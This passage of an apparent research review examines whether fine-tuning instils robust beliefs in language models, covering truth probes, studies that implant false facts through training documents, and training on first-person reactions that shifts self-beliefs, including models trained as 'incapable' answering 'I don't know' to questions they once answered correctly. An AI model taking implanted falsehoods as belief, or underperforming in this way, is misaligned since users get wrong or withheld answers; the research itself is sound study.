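Sturgeon and colleagues also found that describing a character in a prompt barely changed the probe scores, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt made a probe classify a false fact as true. The prompts may explain the difference, since the first group asked the model to play someone with false beliefs and the second presented a falsehood as fact. But models given the persuasive prompt often abandoned the false fact when challenged, so a standard probe could classify a fact as true even when the model's belief in it was not robust.

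Probe scores weakly predicted whether the model would defend a claim. After fine-tuning on 300 answers, it defended about 7% of claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, too low for a probe score to reliably predict whether a model will defend a particular claim.

### When training on reactions changes other answers

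The effects of some first-person training spread beyond the wording it teaches. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from a theory in cognitive therapy that a core belief about oneself shapes a person's reactions, memories and explanations. They wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who holds one of the three opposite beliefs. For each of the six beliefs, they trained a separate version of each of ten models on the corresponding reactions.

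The test described 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each of the six beliefs. It included kinds of questions that the training did not cover, such as how the speaker copes with a problem, what they remember and how they explain an event. On these, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect.

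A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explains only part of the change. The trained belief made up 46–52% of the choices that shared its negative or positive tone, compared with the third expected if mood were the whole explanation.

The training also affected an unrelated task. Models trained to react as if they believed they were incapable were three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

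These results are stronger evidence of a common source than role-play alone, because training on one kind of answer changed several others in the expected direction. But even after training, the models usually chose replies that expressed other beliefs. Their judgements of other people, including someone the training never mentioned, also changed about as much as their judgements of themselves, so they learned something broader than a belief about themselves.

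### The gap in direct evidence

Researchers have run some of the separating tests on models trained for consistency, but the most thorough results on depth of belief come from models changed in other ways.

| Test | Models trained for consistency | Models changed in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| A relation that training did not cover | Calanzone and colleagues found that training on implication made negation worse | Igoe and colleagues found lower combination errors after training on outcomes |
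| A practical task that depends on a fact | Not tested in the studies described above | Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts affected tasks such as writing code |
| A challenge to an answer | Irpan and colleagues tested resistance to users' suggestions, which their training targeted | Slocum and colleagues and Sutradhar and Roger challenged false facts |
| A changed fact | Akyürek and colleagues tested consequences of new facts, some of which the training text may have stated | Slocum and colleagues tested consequences of implanted facts, with a similar difficulty |
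| Internal evidence | Gautam and colleagues found a shared way of discounting suggestions | Slocum and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes |

The guessing game also tests whether a consistency-trained model keeps one commitment over time, but the training targeted the side question used to measure that commitment. The commitment was also a temporary choice rather than a fact the model had learned.

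The results for implanted facts show that fine-tuning can produce beliefs that affect answers to distantly related questions and survive challenges, but they do not show that consistency fine-tuning does this. Document training presents a fact in thousands of different settings, whereas consistency fine-tuning often rewards agreement between short answers. Consistency fine-tuning could therefore have a narrower effect, as paraphrases did in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues.

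A direct experiment could start with facts on which a model contradicts itself. Researchers would train one copy on the correct answers with a reward for agreeing across paraphrases, and a second copy on the same answers without that reward. They would then test both copies on practical tasks, distant inferences and challenges that neither had seen in training. The second copy is essential because learning the correct answers could by itself improve performance on all of these tests.
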